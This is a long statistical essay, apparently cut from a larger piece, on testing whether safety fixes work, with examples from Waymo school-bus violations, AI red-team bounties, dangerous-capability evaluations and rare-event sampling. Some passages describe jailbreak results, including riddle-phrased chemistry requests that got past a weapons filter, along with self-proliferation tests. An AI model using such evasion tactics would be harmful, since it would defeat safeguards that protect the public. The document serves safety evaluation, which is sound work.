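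But Waymo sent the new software to its cars in stages between 5 and 17 November, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), so some of the five passings may have involved cars that still had the old software. Every affected car already had the update when Waymo filed the report on 10 December, although people often speak of passings "after the December recall". A test of the finished fix would therefore start from 17 November.

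The later count is slightly uncertain. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives the district's total as 24 by mid-January, five more than in November. Education Week (2026) gives 23 at the end of January. The total of 24 may also be too low, because the district described a passing on 12 January as the latest, while the NTSB lists another on 14 January. The main calculation uses 24.

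School days are a better measure of exposure than calendar days, because cars can pass stopped school buses only when the buses are running. The first count runs from 19 August, assumed to be the first day of school, to 14 November, the date of the last citation in Waymo's report. That period has 63 weekdays excluding Labor Day, with 56 through 5 November and seven after it. Nineteen passings in 63 school days is 1.5 a week, which matches the district's figure. There are another 27 school days from 18 November to 14 January, excluding Thanksgiving week and two weeks around New Year. The actual calendar may differ by a few days, but that would change the main rate ratio by only a few hundredths.

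### Two dates and two answers

In the district's comparison, there were 14 passings in the 56 school days up to Waymo's letter and five in the seven days after it, so the rate nearly tripled, from 0.25 a day to 0.71. The later period has one ninth of the total exposure, so if the rate had not changed, about two of the 19 passings would be expected in it. The probability of five or more by chance would be 5.2%. The 95% interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.81 to 8.4.

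If the change is dated to 17 November, when the fix was complete, there were 19 passings in the 63 school days before it and five in the 27 days after it, so the rate fell by 39%. The later period has 30% of the exposure. If the rate had not changed, about seven of the 24 passings would be expected in that period, and the probability of five or fewer would be 22.9%. The limits for π are 7.1% and 42.2%, which convert to rate ratios of 0.18 and 1.70.

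| Comparison | Before | After | Rate ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p for a fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's letter of 5 November, counting to 14 November | 14 in 56 days | 5 in 7 days | 2.86 (0.81 to 8.4) | 0.99 |
| Waymo's letter of 5 November, counting to 14 January | 14 in 56 days | 10 in 35 days | 1.14 (0.45 to 2.8) | 0.71 |
| Completed fix, with the rollout counted as "before" | 19 in 63 days | 5 in 27 days | 0.61 (0.18 to 1.7) | 0.23 |
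| Completed fix, with the rollout left out | 14 in 56 days | 5 in 27 days | 0.74 (0.21 to 2.2) | 0.38 |

None of these comparisons is conventionally significant, but they would give readers very different impressions. In the district's comparison, the counts are about eleven times as likely if the rate stayed the same as if it halved. If 17 November and the rollout count as "before", the counts are about 1.5 times as likely if the rate halved as if it stayed the same, which is hardly any evidence either way.

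The last row is the fairest test of the finished software because it leaves out the days when the fleet was running a mix of old and new versions. It suggests a smaller improvement than the other comparison that uses the completed fix. That comparison counts the rollout as "before", which adds five passings in seven days to the baseline and makes the fix look better.

The district had good reason to complain on 20 November, since the passings had continued after it was told that updates were in place. But the high rate after Waymo's letter is an unreliable estimate. The district wrote partly because these five passings had occurred, so regression to the mean may exaggerate the rise. The rise is also smaller if the district's count covered every school day up to 19 November. The later period then had ten days instead of seven, the rate ratio falls to 2.0, and the chance of five or more passings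 rises to 15%.

Waymo's early confidence also went beyond what the Austin counts could support. In early December, the company believed the completed updates had "meaningfully improved performance", according to Shepardson's *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (2025). The district's count had reached 20 by then, according to The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*. There had been only five school days between the fix and 1 December, and the old rate would have produced just one or two passings in that time. Waymo may have had better evidence from its own logs.

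By January there was more data, but still not much. If the fix had halved the rate, a test on 24 passings with this exposure would have reached p < 0.05 only 37% of the time. The p-value also depends on the final count, which is uncertain. With four later passings instead of five, p is 0.14, and with six it is 0.34.

### Which passings the fix could prevent

The district counted every illegal passing, whatever the cause, but Waymo's update addressed one fault. According to Waymo, its cars would stop for a school bus, then drive on to clear the road because the software classified them as blocking the bus. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, triggered this behaviour. Waymo's first known example is from 22 September. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, so it did not link at least seven of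 the district's 19 passings to the fault.

Counting only incidents caused by the fault that the update targeted allows a sharper test. There were 12 citations for that fault in the 45 weekdays between 15 September and 14 November. If the fault caused none of the five later passings, the comparison is 12 in 45 days against none in 27, and p is 0.004, which would be strong evidence that the update fixed the fault. If it caused four of them, p is 0.22. The result therefore depends mostly on what caused a handful of passings, and the company whose fix is under review is best placed to classify them.

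The fifth passing had a different cause, at least in part. On 12 January, according to the NTSB, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Software that made the car more likely to wait might not have prevented this, but a rule against letting a remote worker's answer override the car's cameras might have.

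A test of the software fault could reasonably leave out this passing, but only if it also leaves out earlier passings caused by remote workers. Leaving out only the later one lowers the p-value in the broad comparison from 0.23 to 0.14 without any new evidence about the fix. The passing belongs in the count if the question is whether Waymo's whole service became safer around school buses, because the remote workers are part of the service.

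### More cars on the road

Counting school days accounts for how often buses were running but not for how many Waymo cars could encounter them. The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles. A later recall by Waymo, for software in use before 20 April 2026, covered 3,791, although that total includes a newer generation of vehicles. Both figures are national, and Austin's fleet may have grown faster or slower.

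Fleet growth would make the fix look less effective than it was. If Austin had 25% more Waymo cars on average in the later period, the rate per car fell by 51% rather than 39%, and p is 0.11 rather than 0.23. With 50% more cars, the rate fell by 59% and p is 0.048. A plausible correction for fleet size can therefore make the result significant, which is a good reason not to treat 0.05 as the boundary between a fix that worked and one that did not.

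The tests also treat the passings as independent. If several happened at the same awkward bus stop, the counts contain less information than the intervals imply. But the detection method is unusually good for this kind of data. The district recorded the passings with cameras on its buses, so the count did not depend on Waymo noticing its own failures or on journalists choosing to report them.

### The federal count and the quiet months

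On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal review of the recall, a "recall query" numbered RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the fix. That majority is little evidence that the fix failed unless we also know the vehicles' exposure before and after it.

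Suppose that the regulator's count ran from August 2025 until it opened the query, and that school calendars were like Austin's. There would be about 63 school days before the fix and 170 after it, so an unchanged rate would put 73% of the incidents after the fix. If the incidents were split evenly, the rate would have fallen by about 63%. A 55% majority after the fix would still mean a large improvement, but 90% would mean that the rate had more than tripled. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the filing keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell. The update did not end the passings, since most of the incidents came after it, but the Austin records had already shown that.

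Waymo replied that it had "received no citations since March". About 90 school days passed between the end of March and the opening of the query. At the rate seen in Austin between 18 November and 14 January, there would have been about 17 more passings in that time. If Waymo's reply is complete, and if Austin's cameras and police kept working as before, it is more informative than anything in the table, because chance could not plausibly explain the absence of any passings.

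However, citations and passings are not the same. The district had documented 19 passings by November 2025, while the NHTSA filing lists eight citations from Austin, and Bot Mutiny could not explain the difference. A change in how often the police issue tickets could by itself produce a lull in citations. Waymo's wording also allows for the possibility of citations up to March, four months after the fix. Even if the passings then stopped, a later software release or new instructions for remote workers could have been responsible.

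Waymo could answer much of this by publishing, from its own logs, how many stopped school buses its cars met and how many they illegally passed, before 5 November and after 17 November. Each encounter would then be a trial, so fleet growth and school calendars would no longer matter, and anyone could run Fisher's exact test on the counts.

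## What it means when no failures are found after a fix

A clean record after a fix can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but it can't prove that the rate is now zero. The limit depends on how many chances to fail the system has had.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each session, independently of the other sessions. The probability of n clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The *zero-failure bound* is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

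(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n unless n is very small. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean trials, the exact bound is 0.994% and the rule gives 1%. If the true rate were higher than the exact bound, 300 trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to tests of AI models. AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, so if a model refuses them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would pass the whole set 59% of the time. To keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, a tester needs 299 clean trials to rule out a failure rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

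These figures assume independent trials. Test prompts often come from a few templates. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, 300 clean trials carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, so the bound roughly doubles. The bound also applies only to the kind of input in the test. Kaur compared two popular attack benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the user queries. Applying the bound to real use therefore requires a separate argument that the test is representative.

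### A failure that used to occur once in 10,000 sessions

Suppose an agent used to delete the wrong file once in 10,000 sessions, and the team has patched it. If the patch did nothing, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no wrong deletions in the next 10,000 sessions. For 95% confidence, the team needs 29,956 sessions without a failure to rule out the old rate, 59,914 to show that the rate has at least halved, and about 300,000 to show a tenfold reduction.

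This assumes the team knows the old rate well. If "once in 10,000" comes from a single failure in 10,000 sessions, the two-period test from the previous section needs 190,000 clean sessions to reach p = 0.05. If it comes from ten failures in 100,000 sessions, the test needs about 35,000.

Requiring zero failures also rejects many useful fixes. A patch that halves the failure rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 29,956 sessions without a failure, and one that cuts the rate tenfold has only a 74% chance. A longer test that allows some failures rejects fewer useful fixes. At the old rate, the team would expect 19 or 20 failures in 195,000 sessions, so it could accept the patch if there were 12 or fewer. A patch with no effect would pass this test about 5% of the time, and one that halves the rate would pass about 81% of the time.

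Restarting the count after each failure is a worse mistake. A team may see a failure, make a small adjustment and begin a new run of 29,956 sessions. Even if the adjustments do nothing, each run has a 5% chance of being clean, and the team will get a clean run after about 190,000 sessions on average. A report of a clean run should therefore include the earlier runs.

### Testing that a dangerous capability is absent

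The same reasoning applies when a developer says that a model can't do something dangerous. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat this as a one-sided test. The developer has to reject the hypothesis that the model succeeds at least as often as some threshold, and with too little data has to say that the question is open. They found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability were too small for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For example, ten failed attempts at a task are still compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

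They also propose sequential testing, which lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The method, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, keeps a running likelihood ratio between two failure rates. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the logarithm of this ratio as

L = S log(p₁/p₀) + (n − S) log[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

where S is the number of failures in n trials, p₀ is the old or unacceptable rate and p₁ is the lower rate that the tester hopes for.

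For the file-deleting agent, p₀ is 1 in 10,000 and p₁ is 1 in 20,000. With a false-alarm risk of about 5% and a planned power of 80%, the team accepts the patch once the results are 16 times as likely under a halved failure rate as under an unchanged one. This takes about 55,000 sessions with no failures, and each failure adds nearly 14,000. The team gives up if failures come too fast, for example three in the first 10,000 sessions. If the patch really halved the rate, the test would take roughly 135,000 sessions on average, about 30% fewer than the fixed plan of 195,000. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

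Testing many capabilities raises the chance that at least one gets a clean record by luck. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer corrections for this. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With 20 capabilities and a failure-rate threshold of 1%, each needs 597 clean trials rather than 299. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which concerns studies of whether AI helps people do harm, warns that strict corrections like this can hide real risks. Both recommendations make sense, because a stricter test makes its starting assumption harder to reject. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start by assuming the model is dangerous, so a correction makes it harder to declare the model safe, whereas the studies of harm start by assuming the model gives no dangerous help, so a correction makes it harder to notice when it does.

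### Failures that take several steps

Some failures require an agent to get through several stages. Testers often start the agent at each stage separately, because it almost never completes the whole task. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) examine what testers can infer about a long campaign of attempts from a record with no successes.

In a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, two of Google's Gemini models tried a four-stage task related to self-proliferation. Each model failed all ten unguided runs at every stage. If the stages are equally hard, a model's forty failures are compatible, at 97.5% confidence, with a success rate of up to 8.8% per stage. Its chance of passing all four stages in a row is then at most about 1 in 16,600.

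The risk over many attempts depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the record limits the chance of completing the task to below 1% for at least 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one stage. A more exact computer-assisted calculation extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes, which don't have to be consecutive, and the same record supports the 1% limit for just ten attempts. Giving an agent persistent memory can therefore remove most of the assurance from an earlier test, even if the agent gets no better at any single stage.

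Even these figures depend on assumptions that the test cannot check. They assume that the agent does no better from states it reaches on its own than from those the testers prepared, that it has no other route to the goal, and that no hidden condition helps it at several stages at once. Suppose one campaign in 100 has a leaked password that makes every attempt succeed. Tests of two separate stages would each show a 1% success rate, which suggests a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both in two attempts, but the real chance is 1 in 100.

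### What red-teamers find

Red-teamers look for failures and change their approach when something doesn't work, so their findings are not a random sample of what users will encounter. A hundred prompts that each build on the last are closer to one trial than to a hundred. Kaur recommends counting the whole campaign as one trial and repeating it with a tester who has seen none of the earlier work.

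The exposure is the effort spent searching. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports an unusually detailed before-and-after comparison of this kind, covering four versions of a filter meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk finding if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and as universal if it worked on all eight.

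| Filter | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per million queries | Reported time to find an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 27 hours on average for four universal attacks |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 100 hours for one universal attack |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 33 hours on average |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 30 hours for the only finding |

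The rate of findings fell by 73% between the first version and the last. But the last round had only one finding, so the 95% interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.006 to 1.8, and the one-sided p-value is 0.15. The three newer filters all read the model's answer together with the user's question, so pooling them is a reasonable way to test whether that helps. Together they had eight findings in 993,000 queries, which gives p = 0.045. This is modest evidence of an improvement, and it is weaker if findings from the same tester tend to be similar.

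The rounds also differed in ways unrelated to the filters. From the third round on, sending queries no longer used up testers' credits. This may have encouraged testers to send more queries for each serious idea, which would have lowered the rate per query. The company replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and cut the rewards for less universal attacks. The underlying Claude model also changed, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little.

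Hours may be a better measure of testing effort than queries, but they are hard to establish. The production version received an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and the paper on it does not give the number of testers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to an earlier test of the original filter, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. About 183 took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. The 90% interval for that estimate is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so any rate per hour is uncertain by about a factor of two, even before accounting for uncertainty from the number of findings.

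Nobody found a universal attack on the production version in 1,736 hours of attempts. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about one per 580 hours of similar effort. Ten full-time attackers would work 580 hours in about a week and a half, and better attackers may need less time. Participants in the bounty programme also found no universal attack on the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

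### Closing one route

A fix can stop a known attack without stopping similar ones. Some testers got past the previous-generation filter by asking for chemistry in riddles, with ingredients such as "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". A filter that blocked only those phrases would pass a retest with the same riddle, but a tester could write another. Repeating the original attack therefore checks only that the patch is installed. To find out whether the patch stops this kind of attack, the team needs new examples from people who don't know how the patch works.

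The team also needs to know that its testers could have found the weakness. Kaur calls for a *positive control*, a model known to have the weakness, and after a patch the unpatched version is the obvious choice. The strength of the evidence from a failed attack campaign depends on how often the campaign breaks both unsafe and safe versions. Suppose it breaks unsafe versions 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the version is safe by nine, so even odds become a probability of 90%. If the campaign instead breaks safe versions 85% of the time, for instance because the judge flags harmless answers, a failed campaign multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

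This is a problem for automated tests built from known attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a toolkit that recombines the building blocks of existing jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) into several hundred thousand prompts. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak in the two strongest models. This result is useful evidence about recombined attacks, but much weaker evidence about whether someone could invent a new one that works.

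### Time to first finding

Teams sometimes report how long it took to break a system instead of how many times it broke. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours.

Search times vary a lot, so even a 40-fold difference may not be decisive. If each figure comes from one search, and a success is equally likely at any moment of the search, the 95% interval for the ratio of average times runs from 1.1 to about 1,600. The later model was probably harder to break, but how much harder is very uncertain. The comparison also covers everything that changed between the two models, so it can't show which safeguard helped.

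The shortest time in a round is even harder to interpret, because it depends on the number of findings. If successful attacks on two filters take equally long on average, the fastest of 13 against one filter will usually take much less time than a single success against the other. The production filter in the Anthropic tests had the longest minimum time, 30 hours, but it had only one finding, and that time was close to the two-stage cascade's average of 33 hours. Findings per hour use more of the evidence, provided that the same testers attack both versions. Time to first finding makes more sense when a team has to stop at the first success, but the team should then also report the hours spent on unsuccessful searches.

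### Failure types nobody has seen

A patch addresses known failures. Some of the remaining risk comes from types of failure that have not appeared yet, and *Good–Turing estimation* can estimate their combined probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains that the estimate is the share of samples whose type has occurred exactly once. If six types of failure each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the estimated chance that the next session shows a new type is about 0.6%.

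The reasoning is that the sample nearly missed the types seen once, so it probably missed others like them. But the error bound in the same paper allows this estimate to be off by as much as 16 percentage points at 95% confidence, and reducing that margin to one point would take more than 250,000 sessions.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter bound that stays valid however often the team checks it. The method works like a series of bets that the chance of a new failure type has fallen below some level u. The running total grows by a small factor after each session with nothing new and shrinks sharply when a new type appears. If the total ever reaches 20 times its starting value, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below u. With the largest bets, each session with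 nothing new multiplies the total by 1 + u, so reaching that threshold takes about 3/u such sessions, the same number as the rule of three gives. The full method spreads its bets over many starting dates, because nearly every failure is new early in testing.

The researchers tested it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 types of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new type in the next session was below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a weak guarantee, but it is to be expected when agents fail in so many different ways. Having people check only some of the failure labels reduced the number of human labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

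A team can define a new type of failure as any failure that its existing fixes would not prevent. The bound then covers the risk left after all the fixes so far. It does not account for severity, so a new way of misformatting a file counts as much as a new way of deleting one.

*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the probability of the most common type not yet seen. If there are M possible types, a simple bound is log(M/α)/n, where n is the number of sessions and α is the permitted error. With 100 types, 10,000 sessions and α = 0.05, no unseen type is likely to be more common than about 1 in 1,300. A hundred types just below that limit could still add up to nearly 8%, so this bound does not replace the one on their combined probability. M has to include every possible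 type, because counting only the unseen ones makes the bound too low. When the number of types is unlimited, no useful bound can be set in advance from the number of sessions alone.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing to conditions that testers have seen, but too rarely to judge how the system behaves in them. All these methods need something close to random sampling, so they don't suit red-team findings. Testers repeat a trick that works, or avoid it if they are rewarded for novelty, and either habit changes how many failure types appear exactly once.

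### The least favourable prior

The rule of three doesn't use anything the team knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis can, but with no failures in the data its result depends heavily on the prior, and few people can honestly specify a whole probability distribution. Bayesian shrinkage estimates the prior from the records of similar systems. Reliability engineers have another method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires only one or two beliefs and uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

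*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to driverless cars. The assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a lower limit on the rate. Many priors fit those two statements, so the assessor uses the one that gives the least support to the claim being assessed, for example that the failure rate is at most p, where p is higher than ε.

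For a clean record, the worst prior is easy to find. If the system met its goal, assume that it only just did, so that its rate is exactly ε. If it missed the goal, assume that its rate is barely above p, because that is the unacceptable system most likely to produce a clean record. After n clean sessions, the probability that the claim is true is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

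If p is 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1 in 100,000, a team that was 80% confident of meeting the goal needs about 17,300 clean sessions to become 95% confident. A team that started at 50% needs about 32,700, and one that started at 20% needs about 48,100. The rule of three requires 29,956 regardless of what the team believed. Prior knowledge therefore reduces testing only if the team had good reason for confidence, such as a record of similar fixes that held up.

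The method gives much lower confidence once a failure occurs. With 50% prior confidence, 50,000 clean sessions give 99% confidence in the claim. If one of those sessions fails, and the lower limit on the failure rate is 1 in 10 million, confidence drops to 13%. Under the worst prior, a system that met its goal would now be nearly perfect, so it would hardly ever have produced that failure. The standard confidence bound for one failure in 50,000 sessions is still just under 1 in 10,000. Most of the difference between these results comes from the lower limit, so a team should settle on a limit it can defend before testing starts.

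### When plain testing is too slow

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure's probability is below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure. Rare-event sampling reduces the number of trials by making the failure artificially common, then adjusting the estimated probability to correct for this.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust the weights of a copy of the model until the copy produces the failure often. They sample responses from the copy and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the copy. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate. They validated the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, for which they had independent reference values. In the easiest setting to verify, where the event was the appearance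 of a particular token, the method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million.

The models were small, though (GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2), and the estimates were rough. With 128 samples each on GPT-2, the error at the 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. At that accuracy, a team comparing a model before and after a fix could miss a tenfold improvement, so it would need more samples or a much larger effect.

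*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a rare failure occurs without changing the model. The method pauses partly written responses, copies those that seem to be heading towards the failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts each response's weight in the estimate to compensate. A poor signal for choosing which responses to copy makes the estimate noisier, but it is still right on average. The paper tests the method on safety tasks with both small models and modern large ones. A team can also reuse the same samples if it changes its definition of a failure.

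These methods can also give false reassurance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several of them on models with one, two and four layers, where the rare event was an unusual next token. Methods that search through possible inputs often found none that triggered the event, and so estimated its probability as exactly zero. Another method tended to overestimate, which is preferable when missing a failure does more harm than a false alarm.

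The most practical way to judge a fix with Yang's and Liu's methods is to compare the old and new models on the prompt from an incident. Both methods estimate the chance of a specified failure on a fixed prompt, so a team can make this comparison even if both models would pass 10,000 ordinary trials. The published tests cover models writing text, and an agent that works for hours with outside tools would be much harder to sample this way.

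## Permutation tests when whole deployments or training runs are the units

The tests so far treat sessions, prompts or failures as independent, but anything unusual about a deployment or training run affects all its sessions. A *permutation test* accounts for this by treating each deployment or run as a single observation.

### Reassigning the change

Suppose a company runs six customer-service agents with equal traffic, each for a different client, and adds a filter to three chosen at random. Over the next month, the three with the filter have 2, 3 and 5 failures, and the three without it have 4, 7 and 9.

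The test starts from the *sharp null*, the hypothesis that the change affected no unit. Each deployment would then have had the same number of failures with or without the filter, so the team knows what every other assignment of the filter would have produced. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a statistic, such as the average number of failures with the filter minus the average without it. Here it is 3.33 − 6.67, or −3.33.
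2. List every way of giving the filter to three of the six deployments. There are C(6, 3) = 20.
3. Recompute the statistic for each assignment, leaving the failure counts as they are.
4. Find the share of assignments, including the real one, with a result at least as extreme as the real result. This share is the p-value.

Only the assignment that gives the filter to the deployments with 2, 3 and 4 failures would show a bigger improvement than the real one. The real assignment ranks second of 20, so the one-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

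The conditional binomial test gives 0.049 for the same records, because 10 of the 30 failures fell in half of the exposure. But that test assumes all six deployments would have the same failure rate without the filter. The permutation test doesn't need that assumption, and its p-value reflects how much the deployments differ. If they already differed before the change, the team can reduce this noise by comparing each deployment's rise or fall from the month before.

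### The lowest possible p-value

The p-value can't be lower than one divided by the number of possible assignments. With three changed and three unchanged deployments, the minimum is 1/20, or 0.05. With four of each, it is 1/70, or 0.014. With one changed deployment among eight, it is 1/8, or 0.125, so the result can't reach 0.05 however large the improvement. Reaching 0.05 with one changed deployment would take at least 19 unchanged ones. The same limit applies when a team ranks a changed unit against placebo tests in a synthetic control analysis.

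More transcripts from the same deployments don't lower the smallest p-value the permutation test can give. If each of the six agents had a hundred times the traffic and the same failure rate, there would be 1,000 failures with the filter and 2,000 without it. The binomial p-value would be practically zero, but the permutation p-value would still be 0.10, because the extra transcripts would make each deployment's failure rate more precise without adding to the number of deployments.

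A design that can reach a p-value of 0.05 may still be unlikely to do so. With three changed deployments and three unchanged ones, every changed deployment has to do better than every unchanged one. If the deployments' results follow a normal distribution, this happens 26% of the time when the fix improves them by one standard deviation and 62% of the time when it improves them by two.

### One training run per arm

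With one training run that includes a change and one that doesn't, there are only two ways to assign the change, so a permutation test can't give a p-value below one half and is effectively useless. Anthropic had one run on each side when it compared its two versions of Claude Mythos 5, and evaluating them on more prompts would not have lowered that minimum.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much runs can differ by chance. They fine-tuned small models five times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the model from one seed fulfilled 73% of 440 unsafe requests and the model from another fulfilled 82%. A test that treated the requests as independent would give a p-value of about 0.001 for this difference, even though only the seed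 differed. Most gaps in the study were smaller, but a team that trains only once can't know whether its seed happened to produce an unusually safe model.

The number of runs needed on each side depends on how much they vary. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference the team wants to detect, the usual formula for 80% power at the 5% level is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

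*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies this calculation to runs with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. A team would need 16 runs per arm to detect a 5-point difference, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. Only the spread between independent runs can be used for σ, because the variation between checkpoints of a single run and the sampling error of an evaluation are different quantities.

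σ is hard to estimate from few runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two of three runs with the same recipe scored about 76% and the third scored 68.7%, a gap larger than the effect of any change in the study. This looks more like an occasional bad run than ordinary scatter, and one or two repeats could easily miss such a run. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) estimates σ for a speech model from six runs and warns that the number of runs needed, calculated from that estimate, is accurate only to an order of magnitude. For one comparison, that number fell from five to one when the training data roughly doubled.

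A single pair of runs can still be convincing if the effect is very large. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a charter of rules for assigning ships, then fine-tuned them on examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, one model followed the charter 90% of the time. Another, fine-tuned with 2% of the examples favouring profit instead, followed it 13% of the time. If runs typically vary by 5 or even 10 points, luck with the seed is a very implausible explanation for a 77-point fall. But this argument relies on outside knowledge of how much runs vary, which a single pair can't provide.

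Three other base models that received the same treatment provide some of the missing evidence, because charter-following fell in them too. Four matched pairs have 2⁴ = 16 possible assignments, so a fall in all four gives p = 1/16 ≈ 0.06.

### Random assignment and exchangeability

A permutation test is valid if the team assigned the change at random. The test should then use exactly the assignments that the draw could have produced, as *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals* explains for medical trials that randomise whole groups of patients. Suppose the company had promised the filter to its largest client and chose only the other two deployments at random. There would be 10 possible assignments instead of 20, and the lowest possible p-value would be 0.10.

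If the team didn't choose at random which units to change, it has to argue that the units are *exchangeable*, meaning that if the change did nothing, swapping the "changed" and "unchanged" labels would not alter the probability of any result. This assumption is often reasonable for training runs that differ only in their seed and the change under test. It is much harder to defend for deployments, because somebody usually had a reason for changing some of them first.

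Imbens and Viviano (2023), in *Identification and Inference for Synthetic Controls with Confounding*, distinguish why a unit receives a change from why it receives it at a particular time. For example, which states raise the minimum wage may depend on their industries, while the timing depends on the national economy. If a developer patches its three worst deployments after a bad month, past results have determined both which deployments get the patch and when. Regression to the mean alone could then make those three rank highest for improvement, producing a small p-value even if the patch did nothing.

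A small p-value also doesn't establish that the change helped on average. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, point out that a change can make results more variable without changing their average, and that the test may then reject the sharp null too often to serve as a test of the average. A filter might do this by preventing failures for some clients and causing them for others. To interpret the result as an average improvement, the team has to assume that the change had about the same effect everywhere.

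### When the changed unit is larger or noisier

Ordinary t-tests work very badly with few changed units. In a simulation by Alvarez and colleagues with 100 unchanged units and no real effect, a standard robust t-test raised a false alarm 84% of the time with one changed unit and 15% of the time with five, when the rate should have been 5%. The test fails because it estimates the changed group's noise from that group alone. With only one changed unit, that estimate is zero because the unit equals its own average.

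A permutation test instead compares the changed unit with the spread among the unchanged ones. This works only if the changed unit is about as noisy as the others, and small deployments tend to have noisier failure rates. Suppose a team changes one deployment out of 20, and that deployment has a quarter of the traffic of each of the others. If most of the variation comes from chance in the counts, its failure rate has twice the standard deviation of theirs. If the rates are normally distributed and the fix does nothing, the changed deployment would have the lowest failure rate about 19% of the time, instead of 5%. If it had four times the others' traffic, it would have the lowest rate only about 0.4% of the time, so the test would be far too conservative.

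Choosing the deployment at random keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% on average across all the deployments that could have been chosen. But once the small one has been chosen, the team knows that the risk of a false alarm is 19%. Alvarez and colleagues favour accounting for such known imbalances and review several ways to do it.

| Repair | Main assumptions | Data needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescale results for size | Recorded features, such as traffic, explain the differences in noise | Many unchanged units |
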